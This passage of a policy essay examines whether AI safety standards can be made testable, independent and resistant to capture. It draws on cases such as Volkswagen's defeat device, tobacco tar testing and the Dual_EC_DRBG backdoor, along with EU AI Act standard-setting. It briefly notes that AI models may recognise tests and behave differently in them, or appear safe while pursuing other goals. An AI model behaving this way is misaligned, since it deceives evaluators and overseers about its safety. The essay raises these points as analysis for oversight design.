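| Who rechecks them? | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings | Nobody routinely | Nobody routinely | An accreditation body reviews samples of the certifier's work |

METR and OpenAI's assessors see and publish much more than a typical certifier does, but the developer decides whether to invite them back. Even an evaluator funded by donations rather than fees needs access to do its work, so it has some reason not to embarrass the developer. An outside body that assigned evaluators to developers would remove that pressure.

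Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat because so few organisations have the necessary skills, and METR already works with both companies. A common fund would be simpler, since a fee that is large for an evaluator is tiny for a frontier developer. For now, readers can at least compare the conditions that evaluators accept. Transluce plans to describe its own conditions using AEF-1, a standard for evaluators' working conditions from the AI Evaluator Forum.

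In one way, AI is easier to recheck than pollution. A factory's emissions may change within days, but a developer can save an exact copy of a model, so a second team can repeat a sample of the first team's tests on it. Interpreting the results is harder. METR reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. If evaluators were paid more for agreeing with the second team, as Gujarat's auditors were for matching the colleges' results, they might learn to give the conventional answer.

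Gujarat's auditors also reported to a regulator that could shut down a plant, which is probably why honest reports led to cleaner factories. Anthropic and OpenAI have not given their evaluators the power to stop a model. If a developer ignores a bad report, the evaluators can tell the public, or in Transluce's case the board's safety committee, and hope that someone with more power acts on it.

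## Can AI safety be written as a testable requirement in time?

Even an honest evaluator with full access to a developer needs something definite to check. Suppose a standard requires models to be "sufficiently resistant to misuse", and one evaluator would pass a model that another would fail. A reckless developer can hire the first evaluator and skip safety work that a careful developer paid for. A standard therefore protects the careful developer only if two competent evaluators would reach the same verdict on the same model.

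### A property, a test and a threshold

Testers can agree on whether a model meets a standard only if the standard defines a property, a test and a threshold. The property might be how often a model helps with requests to write malicious software. The test specifies which requests to make and under what conditions, and the threshold might be helping with at most 5% of them.

The European Commission judges draft standards for the AI Act in a similar way. In its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, the Commission explains that a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and that its tests should be reproducible. Requirements should also concern the product rather than the competence or resources of the company that makes it.

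Even with a precise requirement, test results depend partly on chance. Suppose a model would help with 4% of all such requests, which is low enough to pass. A tester who tries 100 randomly chosen requests will pass it only 79% of the time, and two such testers will disagree about a third of the time. If each tries 1,000 requests, they will disagree about 9% of the time. The standard therefore also has to specify how many requests to test.

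### What "accurate" and "robust" leave open

The AI Act demands "appropriate" accuracy. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this leaves undecided, using the example of software that checks pictures of moles for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. One app claimed 99.8% accuracy, but melanoma is so rare that a program could score about as well by calling every mole healthy.

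Suppose three systems examine 10,000 moles, of which 20 are melanomas.

| System | Melanomas found | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, which calls every mole healthy | 0 | 0 | 99.8% |
| B | 18 | 500 | 95.0% |
| C | 12 | 50 | 99.4% |

The useless system has the highest accuracy. B misses six fewer melanomas than C but raises 450 more false alarms, so B is better only if one missed melanoma is worse than 75 false alarms. No measurement can settle whether it is, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that some people object to weighing a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service at all.

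Testers also have to choose which pictures to use. Melanoma can look different in different populations, so results from one group may be a poor guide to results in another. Even a collection with the right shares of women and Black patients may include too few Black women to measure how well the system works for them.

The Act's requirement of robustness, roughly how well a system keeps working when conditions change, is just as open to interpretation. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that the requirement means little until someone specifies which aspect of performance must stay stable, and under which changes. It compares two systems that detect disease in medical images. Researchers tested the first, for kidney cancer, with six kinds of attack that alter an image to fool the software. The second, for tuberculosis, was trained on X-rays from a Chinese hospital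 and tested on American ones. A system that withstands the attacks might still fail on images from another country, and vice versa.

Tamponi and colleagues propose general standards for shared principles, more specific ones for each field, and a repository of tests that experts keep up to date. This would help testers agree, but it would also require writing many more documents, and the standards bodies are already late with the general standards.

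### What a standard can specify today

Some of a frontier developer's safety measures are much easier to specify than others.

| Requirement | What two testers could agree on | What they might still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the model's weights | Whether two employees approved each copy | Whether a skilled thief could get in another way |
| Report serious incidents within 15 days | The date of the report | Whether the incident was serious, and when the developer discovered it |
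| Document risks before release | Whether the document exists and covers the listed topics | Whether its reasoning is sound |
| Run a named test | The score, if the standard fixes the conditions | Whether the score predicts harm in real use |

A security standard could set several levels of protection rather than a single pass mark. In 2024, researchers at RAND, a US research institute, proposed five levels for model weights, from one that would stop amateurs to one that might withstand the most capable states. The top level is hard to verify, because a team hired to test it by attacking doesn't have a state's resources.

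When a standard names a specific test, small differences in how the test is run can reverse the result. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of breaking into a practice computer each time it tries. A tester who allows one attempt will probably report that the model can't break in. With 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 87%. The standard therefore has to specify the number of attempts, the time allowed and the tools the model may use.

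International work has begun on some of these subjects. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) lists a reporting framework for AI incidents and a specification for red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Both were still under development in November 2025.

It is much harder to specify how a model must behave outside tests. If a model passes all of 10,000 randomly chosen tests, a tester can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 3 times in 10,000. A model that handles 100 million conversations a day could still fail 30,000 times a day. Even this estimate assumes that the tests resemble what users do.

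A standard cannot yet require a model to have safe goals. A model may behave well in a test because its goals are safe, or because behaving well serves some other goal in that situation. Researchers have no agreed way to measure which is the case, so a standards committee cannot set a threshold.

### Arguments instead of pass marks

When no single test is enough, a developer can write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry introduced the method in 1965, and Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks now include it.

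In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without enough of the method. Aircraft engineers justify an engine's safety by the decisions they made throughout its design, and tests are only part of their evidence. Many AI safety cases instead justify releasing a finished model on the grounds that testers haven't found dangerous behaviour in it. Feakins and colleagues also criticise a published example that uses test evidence as direct support for the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no argument connecting the evidence to the claim.

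No agreed standard specifies what a safety case for a frontier model must contain. A standard could require the case to cover the model's whole life, from design to retirement. But Feakins and colleagues oppose turning the arguments themselves into fixed rules, because a safety case has to change with the system and how people use it.

That flexibility may suit engineers, but it is a problem for a careful developer that wants its rivals to meet the same requirements, because two reviewers can read the same argument and reach different conclusions. A reckless developer may also produce what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that satisfies a reviewer without making the system safer.

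### Why drafters settle for procedures

A committee that can't agree on a threshold may still agree that every company must choose one, justify it and keep a record. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the AI Act's accuracy standard to work largely this way. Experts don't agree on acceptable error rates, and standards bodies tend to avoid hard value judgements. The same procedure can cover both hiring software and medical scanners, and it goes out of date more slowly than a test. Tamponi and colleagues warn that AI benchmarks can become obsolete within months.

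The order in which Europe's standards are appearing fits this explanation. The drafters of EN 18286, which covers a company's procedures, agreed unanimously on a text in October 2025. The standards on data quality and bias did not yet have full working drafts then.

As with ISO 42001 and the EU's code of practice, a careful developer can still fall behind a rival that accepts more risk and documents its reasons just as well. A procedure helps more when it limits a developer's freedom to set the threshold. For example, a standard could require the developer to publish its threshold before testing. Auditors could easily check the dates, and the developer could no longer relax the threshold after a bad result. It could still choose a lenient threshold at the start, but its rivals and customers would see it.

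### When carmakers designed for the test

Another weakness of a precise test is that companies can prepare for it. Until 2017, Europe measured the fuel use and emissions of new cars with the New European Driving Cycle. The car ran on rollers in a laboratory for just under 20 minutes, following a fixed pattern of speeds that any laboratory could repeat.

The test's driving pattern was much gentler than real driving. The car accelerated slowly, stood still for about a quarter of the time and kept its air conditioning off. Carmakers could also legally start with a fully charged battery and fit systems that switch off the engine when the car stops. They had good reason to fit these systems, which saved more fuel in the test than on a motorway.

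The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, compared official figures with what drivers recorded. In 2001, new cars emitted about 9% more carbon dioxide on the road than in the laboratory. By 2015, the gap had grown to about 42%.

| New cars in the EU | 2001 | 2015 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official average, grams of CO₂ per km | 170 | 120 | −29% |
| Estimated average on the road | 185 | 170 | −8% |

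On these figures, about 70% of the official improvement did not occur in real driving. A carmaker that spent money on real savings got no more official credit than one that spent it on improving its test results.

Volkswagen went further and broke the law. Software in its diesel cars detected tests from signs such as a steering wheel that stayed still while the wheels turned. The software ran the pollution controls properly during tests but cut them back on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars with measuring equipment on board. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

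From September 2017, the EU phased in a more realistic laboratory cycle and an additional road test. These changes reduced the problem, but fuel meters in petrol and diesel cars registered in 2021 showed that the cars still emitted about a fifth more carbon dioxide than their official figures.

AI models can also recognise tests and may behave differently in them. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to do this, but a model may do it without anyone at the developer intending it.

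Testers could respond by keeping their tasks secret, changing them often and checking models in ordinary use. But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to confirm a result, and frequent changes make it harder for two testers to reach the same verdict. One compromise is to publish the method and the threshold, and draw the tasks at random from a large secret pool. Testers would then have to prevent leaks and make sure each draw was equally difficult.

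### How commercial stakes slow a committee

If a committee takes years to agree on a test, the models the test was meant for may be long out of date. The committee spends some of that time on technical work and some on bargaining. Simcoe separated the two in *Standard Setting Committees* (2010; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2012), using records from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the standards the internet runs on.

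The IETF began as a mostly academic and government group, but the internet soon became commercial. The share of IETF participants from private organisations rose from about 50% in 1993 to more than 80% by 2001. Microsoft and AOL, for example, brought their fight over instant messaging into one of its committees.

Simcoe analysed 2,601 drafts submitted to the IETF between 1993 and 2003. Some became standards, which the IETF endorses. Others became informational or experimental papers, which go through the same publication process without an endorsement. Companies have little reason to fight over those papers, so the time they take to publish shows how long a document takes when little money is at stake.

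Standards took an average of 774 days and the other papers 595. Standards may be more complex, so this difference alone doesn't prove that commercial conflict delayed them. Simcoe examined whether a larger private-sector share in a committee slowed its standards more than its other papers. Each additional percentage point added 7.8 days. The share rose by about 30 points during the 1990s, which adds 234 days, or nearly eight months, to a typical standard.

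In Simcoe's model, some delay is useful because the proposals improve while the committee waits. Delay becomes excessive when companies profit from having their own design chosen and the winner can't easily compensate the losers. Drafts from academic and non-profit authors took three to six months longer, perhaps because they had less to offer in return for support.

The eight-month figure may be too low for AI safety. Internet companies argued about which protocol to adopt, but most wanted one because their products had to work together. A developer that expects a safety standard to raise its costs may prefer none, in which case it gains from every month of delay.

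### Europe's missed deadlines

European Parliament Research records how far the AI Act's standards have fallen behind.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI by April 2025 |
| June 2025 | After they missed that date, the Commission extended the deadline to August 2025, which they also missed |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopted a faster procedure and aimed to finish by the end of 2026 |
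| Mid-2026 | The EU postponed the high-risk rules, by 16 months for listed uses such as hiring and by a year for AI in regulated products |
| October 2026 | EN 18286 gained legal effect, while the other requested standards remained unfinished |

Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* describes a committee of hundreds of experts from 35 countries, with heated disputes over its working methods and who may take part. In another article, Smith adds that the Commission asked for standards in areas with no established practice to write down. Standards on simpler subjects have also faced long delays, and the revision of one cement standard went on for more than a decade.

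The delay is partly because testable requirements are hard to write. When Commission officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, one of the main problems they found was the level of detail in the technical requirements.

Normally, CEN and CENELEC put a finished draft out for public enquiry, in which national standards bodies vote and anyone can comment. The committee revises the draft in response, and the national bodies then hold a formal vote before publication. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes what the two bodies changed in October 2025. A small group of already active experts would complete six of the most delayed drafts, and the larger working groups would see these only for information and final comments. If the enquiry vote was positive, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote and leave the comments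 for the next version.

MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025) reported that several key participants in the work opposed the decision. Committee members warned that it could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, according to *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a summary by the law firm CMS. ETUC reported that the chair then prepared a plan to carry out the decision while taking experts' concerns into account.

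Skipping a vote saves time only if a draft is ready to be voted on. Most of these drafts had fallen behind long before that stage, and they were still unfinished a year after the decision.

### Does a faster procedure cost fairness?

Because the drafting group is small, people who can spend a lot of time on standards have more influence. A large company can pay an employee to do little else, while a small software firm may not read a draft until the public enquiry. If the firm then finds that a requirement is unworkable, the drafters can put off addressing its comment until the next version, and the flawed requirement may have legal effect in the meantime.

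This is more worrying because the accelerated drafts, according to CMS, cover trustworthiness, datasets and bias. In these areas the choice of metric can decide whose errors count most, so these requirements most need comments from the people they affect.

Small firms and the public do have representatives. An association for small businesses leads the working group that drafted EN 18286, and the EU pays consumer, environmental and trade union organisations to take part in standards work. The consumer organisation ANEC receives about €1.37 million a year, but has to spread it across standards for every kind of product, not just AI.

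Delay can be unfair too. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU has only given itself more time. During the 16 extra months, a company that tests its hiring software carefully has to compete with others that aren't yet required to test theirs. Late standards can also be expensive for small companies. Smith recalls that before the EU adopted cybersecurity standards for radio equipment in 2025, nearly all manufacturers had to plan for costly outside assessments.

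A committee could save time without giving a small group of participants so much control. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) models consensus as a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give up. Waiting can help the better proposal win, but an immediate random choice is sometimes better because it avoids delay. Letting a neutral person break the deadlock can improve on both, even if that person doesn't know which proposal is better. For the AI Act, a neutral editor could have a month to settle each serious objection from the enquiry and publish the reasons for the decision.

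The Commission could also write its own technical specifications. It said in February 2026 that it had no plans to, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. The European Parliament or a member state can formally object to a standard after the Commission has cited it, and the Commission can then withdraw it. But by then, companies may already have designed their products around it.

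## How do companies capture standards?

Some standards are flawed because a participant wanted them that way. Capture means making a standard, or the body that writes it, serve some participants' interests against its stated purpose. A company does this when it uses a seat on a safety committee to scare customers away from a rival's safe product. Arguing openly for its own design isn't capture, since a committee needs to hear from the people who build the products.

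Capture takes four main forms, and any of them could hurt a careful AI developer.

| Form | What the captor does | Possible effect on a careful AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | Has a rival's product ruled out | Its safer method doesn't count, because the standard recognises only an established company's |
| Weakening | Keeps the requirement easy to meet | A reckless rival earns the same certificate |
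| Delay | Stops the requirement from taking effect | Rivals go on avoiding the safety cost |
| Hidden flaw | Plants a defect that only the captor can use | It follows the standard and is exposed anyway |

### A letter about a boiler

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) writes a boiler code that most US states have made law. A boiler that runs low on water can overheat and explode, so boilers have a device that cuts off the fuel. For decades, McDonnell & Miller dominated sales of these cutoffs. A small competitor, Hydrolevel, sold one with a short time delay, so that a brief dip in the moving water wouldn't shut the boiler down. In early 1971, Hydrolevel won over an important McDonnell & Miller customer, the Brooklyn Union Gas Company.

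John James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. What followed took only a few people:

1. James and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T.R. Hardin, who worked for a boiler insurer. They drafted a letter asking ASME about cutoffs with a time delay, and Hardin suggested changes.
2. Another McDonnell & Miller executive signed the letter and sent it to ASME, whose staff passed it to Hardin as chairman.
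3. Hardin wrote the answer without consulting the rest of the subcommittee. It warned that the water might fall to a dangerous level during the delay, and it went out on ASME's letterhead.
4. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff used the answer to tell customers that Hydrolevel's device broke the code.

In 1972 a customer told Hydrolevel about the letter, and the company complained. By then James had become the subcommittee's chairman. He stepped aside from the discussion but helped write part of the reply, which conceded that the code did not forbid time delays. Hydrolevel's sales didn't recover. A *Wall Street Journal* article in 1974 and a Senate hearing the next year revealed James's role, and Hydrolevel sued.

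McDonnell & Miller's owner and Hardin's employer settled. ASME fought the case and lost, and a jury put the damage at $3.3 million, which US antitrust law triples. In *ASME v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held ASME liable to Hydrolevel, which had by then gone out of business, even though ASME had gained nothing from the scheme. The letter had hurt Hydrolevel because customers trusted ASME's name, and ASME was best placed to stop its volunteers from misusing that name.

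### A roomful of new members

Allied Tube, the largest US maker of steel conduit, needed only money to capture a standard, whereas James needed a seat on a committee. Conduit is the pipe that carries electric wires through a building, and the National Fire Protection Association's electrical code lists the approved kinds. Many state and local governments make the code law, and many insurers won't cover a building that doesn't meet it.

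In 1980, the association considered a proposal to approve plastic conduit, which competed with steel. An expert panel had backed the proposal, but it still needed to pass a vote at the annual meeting. Anyone could join the association and vote. Allied Tube and other steel companies recruited 230 new members, including sales agents and an executive's wife, and spent more than $100,000 on their fees and travel. At the meeting, group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits what to do. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

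Indian Head, whose subsidiary made plastic conduit, appealed to the association's board. The board replied that the steel companies had got around the rules without breaking them. A jury later awarded Indian Head $3.8 million, again before tripling. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court rejected Allied Tube's defence that it had merely lobbied the association, as a company may lobby a legislature.

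The steel companies did have a safety argument, that burning plastic gives off toxic fumes. They could have won with it in the expert panel if it was good enough. The people they recruited added votes but no evidence. Both this case and Hydrolevel's are extreme examples of raising rivals' costs, since the company that captures the standard profits whether or not anyone becomes safer.

### Cigarettes that only a machine found mild

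A company can also keep a test lenient. ISO's standard method for measuring the tar in cigarette smoke uses a machine that takes a two-second, 35-millilitre puff once a minute, a pattern that researchers at the American Tobacco Company described in 1936. Many "light" cigarettes have holes in the filter that let in air and dilute the smoke. The machine leaves these holes open, but smokers often cover them with their lips or fingers, and may take bigger and more frequent puffs. A cigarette could therefore score low for tar on the test and still give its smoker a lot of it.

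In *Whose standard is it, anyway?* (2001), Stella Bialous and Derek Yach traced how the industry kept its influence over the method, partly using internal documents that lawsuits had forced tobacco companies to release. Tobacco employees sat in national delegations to ISO's tobacco committee. CORESTA, an industry research organisation, did much of the technical work that the committee based its standards on. Health experts rarely took part because few could spend years on the settings of a smoking machine.

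European law then used the ISO method to enforce a limit of 10 milligrams of tar per cigarette. In 2018, the Dutch public health institute, RIVM, retested 100 brands with the filter holes blocked and a 55-millilitre puff every 30 seconds, which draws about three times as much smoke a minute as the ISO method. The institute measured between 2 and 26 times as much tar, and the differences were largest for cigarettes whose filters let in the most air.

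The ISO method for testing cigarettes, like Europe's old driving cycle for cars, was easy to repeat but a poor guide to real use. Cigarette makers had the added advantage of helping to write the test. A developer on an AI committee could likewise influence a test by favouring practice tasks that its own models handle well, without breaking any rules.

### How Microsoft's format passed at the second attempt

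By the mid-2000s, some governments wanted to keep their documents in a format that no single company controlled. ISO approved one, OpenDocument, in 2006. Microsoft, which risked losing government sales, put forward its own format, OOXML, through an industry standards body called Ecma. ISO's fast-track procedure gave national standards bodies a few months to study the OOXML specification, which was about 6,000 pages long.

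More than 20 companies, most of them Microsoft's business partners, joined Sweden's national committee just before its August 2007 vote, and the committee voted yes. A Microsoft employee had written to partners offering marketing support if they took part. Microsoft called the offer a mistake and said it had withdrawn it. The Swedish standards body annulled the result because one company had voted more than once, so Sweden abstained. About ten countries had also gained full voting status in the run-up to the international ballot, and most of them voted yes.

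| | Needed to pass | September 2007 | March 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval among full voting members | At least 66.7% | 53% | 75% |
| Disapproval among all countries voting | At most 25% | 26% | 14% |

Between the two results, delegates met in Geneva for five days to settle roughly 1,000 comments. Working eight hours a day would have given them less than two and a half minutes for each. They decided most of them in one batch without discussion. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed against the approval, but ISO and the IEC rejected the appeals. In Norway, 13 of the 23 members of the national committee resigned in protest.

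OOXML doesn't fit neatly into any of the four forms. IBM, which supported OpenDocument, lobbied hard against OOXML, and publishing the format helped other companies' software read Microsoft files. But late joiners could outvote people who had studied the text, and the timetable favoured whoever had written the text. A company trying to capture a standard could use the same weaknesses to shut out a rival or water down a safety requirement.

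### A random number generator with a secret key

Encryption depends on random numbers that an attacker can't guess. In 2006, the US standards agency NIST published a standard that included a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, which was also in an ISO standard. The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American communications and spies on foreign ones, had supplied the design.

The generator keeps a secret number, s, and uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. It is easy to multiply such a point by a number but, as far as anyone has shown, impractical for ordinary computers to work out the number from the result. In each round, the generator does two things:

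1. It multiplies P by s. The horizontal coordinate of the result becomes the new s.
2. It multiplies Q by the new s. The horizontal coordinate of that result, minus 16 bits, is the "random" output.

Now suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number d such that P = dQ. From one output, this person can try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits and so recover the point sQ. Multiplying it by d gives

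d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP,

and the horizontal coordinate of sP is the generator's next secret number. This person can then predict everything that follows, while the output still looks random to anyone without d.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out in August 2007 that such a number could exist, but they couldn't prove that the NSA had it. A cautious user could have generated new points, but a product that needed US government certification had to use the published ones and keep the suspected flaw.

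In September 2013, the *New York Times* reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden indicated that the NSA had written the standard and planted the weakness. NIST advised against using the generator that month and later removed it. Reuters then reported that the security company RSA had made Dual_EC_DRBG the default in one of its products under a $10 million contract with the NSA. RSA denied knowingly weakening anything. In 2015, another company, Juniper, disclosed that intruders had tampered with its firewalls. Researchers found that the intruders had replaced Q with a point of their own, which let them use the weakness themselves.

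In this case a state captured the standard, and an antitrust lawsuit was unlikely to stop it. An outside review in 2014 concluded that NIST had relied too heavily on the NSA's cryptographers and needed more cryptographers of its own. A standard for testing AI could have a similar weakness. If testers draw tasks from a secret pool, a developer whose employees helped write those tasks may know them in advance.

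### What made capture possible

| Case | What the captor controlled | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Boiler cutoff | The two top seats on a subcommittee | Few expert seats, and nobody else reviewed the answer |
| Conduit | 230 new votes | Cheap votes |
| Tar | The research behind the test | Participation cost health experts a lot and gained them little |
| OOXML | A long text and friendly late joiners | Cheap votes and too little time |
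| Dual_EC_DRBG | The design | One participant had most of the expertise |

In three of these cases, victims could appeal only to the body they were complaining about. Hydrolevel's complaint went to a subcommittee chaired by its competitor's vice-president. Outsiders exposed what had happened, but slowly. James's role took about four years to become public, and NIST did not advise against the generator until six years after Shumow and Ferguson's warning.

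### Who sits on Europe's AI committee?

JTC 21, the CEN and CENELEC committee that drafts standards for the AI Act, doesn't publish a list of its members. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, used mostly LinkedIn profiles to identify 143 people who said they took part (*Bias baked in*, 2025).

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
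| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

More than half of the company employees worked for European firms. But most of those firms had one person each, while Microsoft and IBM had four.

The campaigners' count is incomplete because the committee has more than 200 experts. In January 2025, the European Commission accepted that industry supplied most of them. A year later, in its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission cited a survey by the committee's inclusiveness group in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half. The survey and the campaigners' count may be closer than they look, because if the 24 consultants called themselves independents, 62% of the members the campaigners counted would not be from companies. Consultants don't have to declare publicly who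 pays them, so neither figure shows how many people were there on a company's behalf.

Who writes a standard and who votes on it matter more than how many people take part. An official on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the text. National standards bodies hold the votes, and each forms its position in its own committee. Companies can join the committee in any country where they have an office. Industry held 30 of 52 places on the Dutch committee, and civil society held 2 of 89 on the British one. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, although the head of a delegation has to present the position agreed by the national committee.

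One anonymous expert described people from seven countries who voiced similar opinions and turned out to "have the same line manager". Anyone who doesn't know that such people share an employer can mistake their agreement for a consensus. Allied Tube's recruits were easier to spot because they sat together. The committee's confidentiality rules also make it harder to find out who employs its members.

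Taking part is harder for outsiders. A participant from a non-profit waited nine months to get access to the documents. In *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act*, Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025) add that the European committee can adopt standards from ISO and the IEC, where smaller European participants have even less influence. A consumer group that wants to shape one of these standards may have to follow two committees.

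### A year lost over ISO 42001

The clearest dispute on the committee was about quality management. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, it unfolded like this:

1. A Microsoft employee edited ISO 42001 at the international level and then served as editor of the matching item on the European committee.
2. Large US technology companies pressed the committee to use ISO 42001 as the quality management standard for the AI Act.
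3. Other experts objected. ISO 42001 dealt with organisations rather than products, and ISO's idea of risk would have let a company weigh harm to people's rights against its own profit.
4. The two sides agreed to go through the text line by line, keep what fitted the Act and rewrite the rest.

The argument delayed the start of work by more than a year. Some people interviewed by Corporate Europe Observatory suspected that technology companies wanted the delay. That is possible, but adopting ISO 42001 unchanged would have been the quickest route, so the companies may instead have wanted a standard they already met. I think the second explanation is more likely, though the delay kept their rivals and the public waiting either way.

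The large companies' push for ISO 42001 failed when the Commission rejected it, and the committee wrote EN 18286 instead. The companies had many members on the committee, but they couldn't choose the standard because the Commission could refuse to give the text legal force, whereas no outside authority had that power over ASME's subcommittee.

### What the Ombudsman decided

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations and meeting minutes, make consultants name their clients, and ensure a better balance of interests. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry that September. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she questioned the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for what standards bodies produce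 or how they produce it. The EU's highest court had already ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law.

The Commission replied that it monitors the work closely, with seven officials registered as observers, but that it held no record of who employs the experts. The committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each person. The observers may recognise many of the experts, but the Commission has no list it could use to check whether seven delegates share an employer.

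By April 2026, Anjinho was satisfied on several points but not on transparency. The court had ordered public access to finished harmonised standards but had not decided whether people may also see minutes and lists of participants, according to the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026). The Commission says that drafts have no legal effect and that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC, which earn money by selling standards.

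Anjinho closed the case on November 25 and found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). The Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, and it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them. She still suggested ways for the Commission to encourage more openness.

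The finding clears the Commission, which Anjinho was investigating, but doesn't establish that the committee is balanced. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations outside her authority, and her suggestions aren't binding.

### Does industry need the seats because it has the expertise?

The Commission defended industry's large role by saying that the work requires technical knowledge and that companies are the main users of the standards. It also rejected applying its own expert groups' conflict-of-interest rules to the committee. Those rules would bar anyone who works for a provider of AI systems, so the committee would lose people it needs.

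This is a good argument for having companies on the committee. Someone who has never built a hiring system may not know which tests are possible. But much of what the committee decides, such as how many missed melanomas are acceptable, is not technical in this sense. Galvagna (2023) argues in *Inclusive AI governance* that standards bodies seem to lack both the expertise and the legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights. A lawyer or a patients' group may be the expert on those questions.

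Dual_EC_DRBG shows that technical questions are open to capture too. NIST trusted the NSA because the NSA knew more about cryptography. A committee that can't check its best-informed member's work has to trust that member's motives. The problem is worse in frontier AI, because a few companies employ most of the people who know how to train and test the most capable models.

### Which remedies would help?

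**Balanced voting** can keep one interest from packing a committee. The American National Standards Institute, which accredits US standards bodies, generally limits each category of interest to a third of a committee that deals with safety. The campaigners counted 78 people from companies and their consultants, and 65 others. If the 78 were treated as one category, at most 32 of them could sit with the other 65. But the electrical association already balanced its expert panels in 1980, and Allied Tube packed the general meeting instead. The association now has a 180-day waiting period for new members, which would have stopped Allied Tube. In Europe, a company can still speak through several countries, so a quota would do little unless members disclosed their employers and clients.

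**Funded public-interest seats** deal with the cost of taking part. The EU gives the four organisations that represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment a total of about €4.2 million a year to work on standards for every kind of product. If a full-time expert costs €150,000 a year, ten for AI alone would cost €1.5 million, which is little compared with the cost of a bad standard. However, these organisations have no vote on the final text, so their experts have to persuade people who do. I would fund drafters first, because experts have more influence when they write the first version than when they comment on later ones.

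**Open drafts** let outsiders find flaws, as Shumow and Ferguson did in a published standard. Their warning also shows that openness achieves little if nobody has to respond to objections. Requiring drafters to reply publicly to every serious objection would make warnings harder to ignore. CEN and CENELEC would lose some income by giving drafts away, but the EU could compensate them.

**Appeal** helps only if someone else hears it. The Commission's review comes closest to this in Europe, and it worked against ISO 42001. But the Commission says it can't interfere with technical content that meets the legal requirements, and a lenient threshold may well meet them. The consumer organisation ANEC wants the Commission to have a permanent team of specialists from several disciplines to assess standards. At a March hearing recorded by the EESC (2026), which advises the EU's institutions, Alejandro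 Moledo del Río of the European Disability Forum went further, saying the EU should stop outsourcing such standards and give them to an accountable body with balanced membership. That would make capture through corporate seats harder, but a public body can also depend on outside experts, as NIST did.

The EU may change some of these rules. On October 6, the Commission proposed a new regulation on standards that would cut the average time to write a standard from six years to four and widen participation for smaller firms (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, 2026). Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, lists new transparency and inclusivity requirements among its main elements. In December, small-business groups welcomed the proposal's aims but called for stronger representation (SBS, *Joint position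 paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation*, 2026). The proposal would also let other standards organisations contribute. That could add expertise and speed, but some of those organisations may include fewer consumer groups and trade unions than CEN and CENELEC do.

**Liability** gave ASME a strong reason to supervise its volunteers, and a case can start without a regulator. Liability works best against exclusion, because the excluded firm knows what it has lost and can sue. It is much weaker against the other forms of capture. A smoker who trusted a low tar figure would have struggled to connect an illness to the machine settings in an ISO standard. A careful AI developer would have similar trouble proving what it lost because a committee set a threshold too low or took an extra year.

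## What about developers who stay outside the standard?

A standard binds only the developers who adopt it, even if it is demanding and no company has captured it. Suppose Google, OpenAI and Anthropic agree to test every new model for an extra three months, and a fourth developer doesn't. The fourth can release first, take customers from the other three and spend the revenue on its next model. The three careful developers no longer race one another, but they may lose the market to a company that cares less about safety, and they are still exposed to any disaster it causes.

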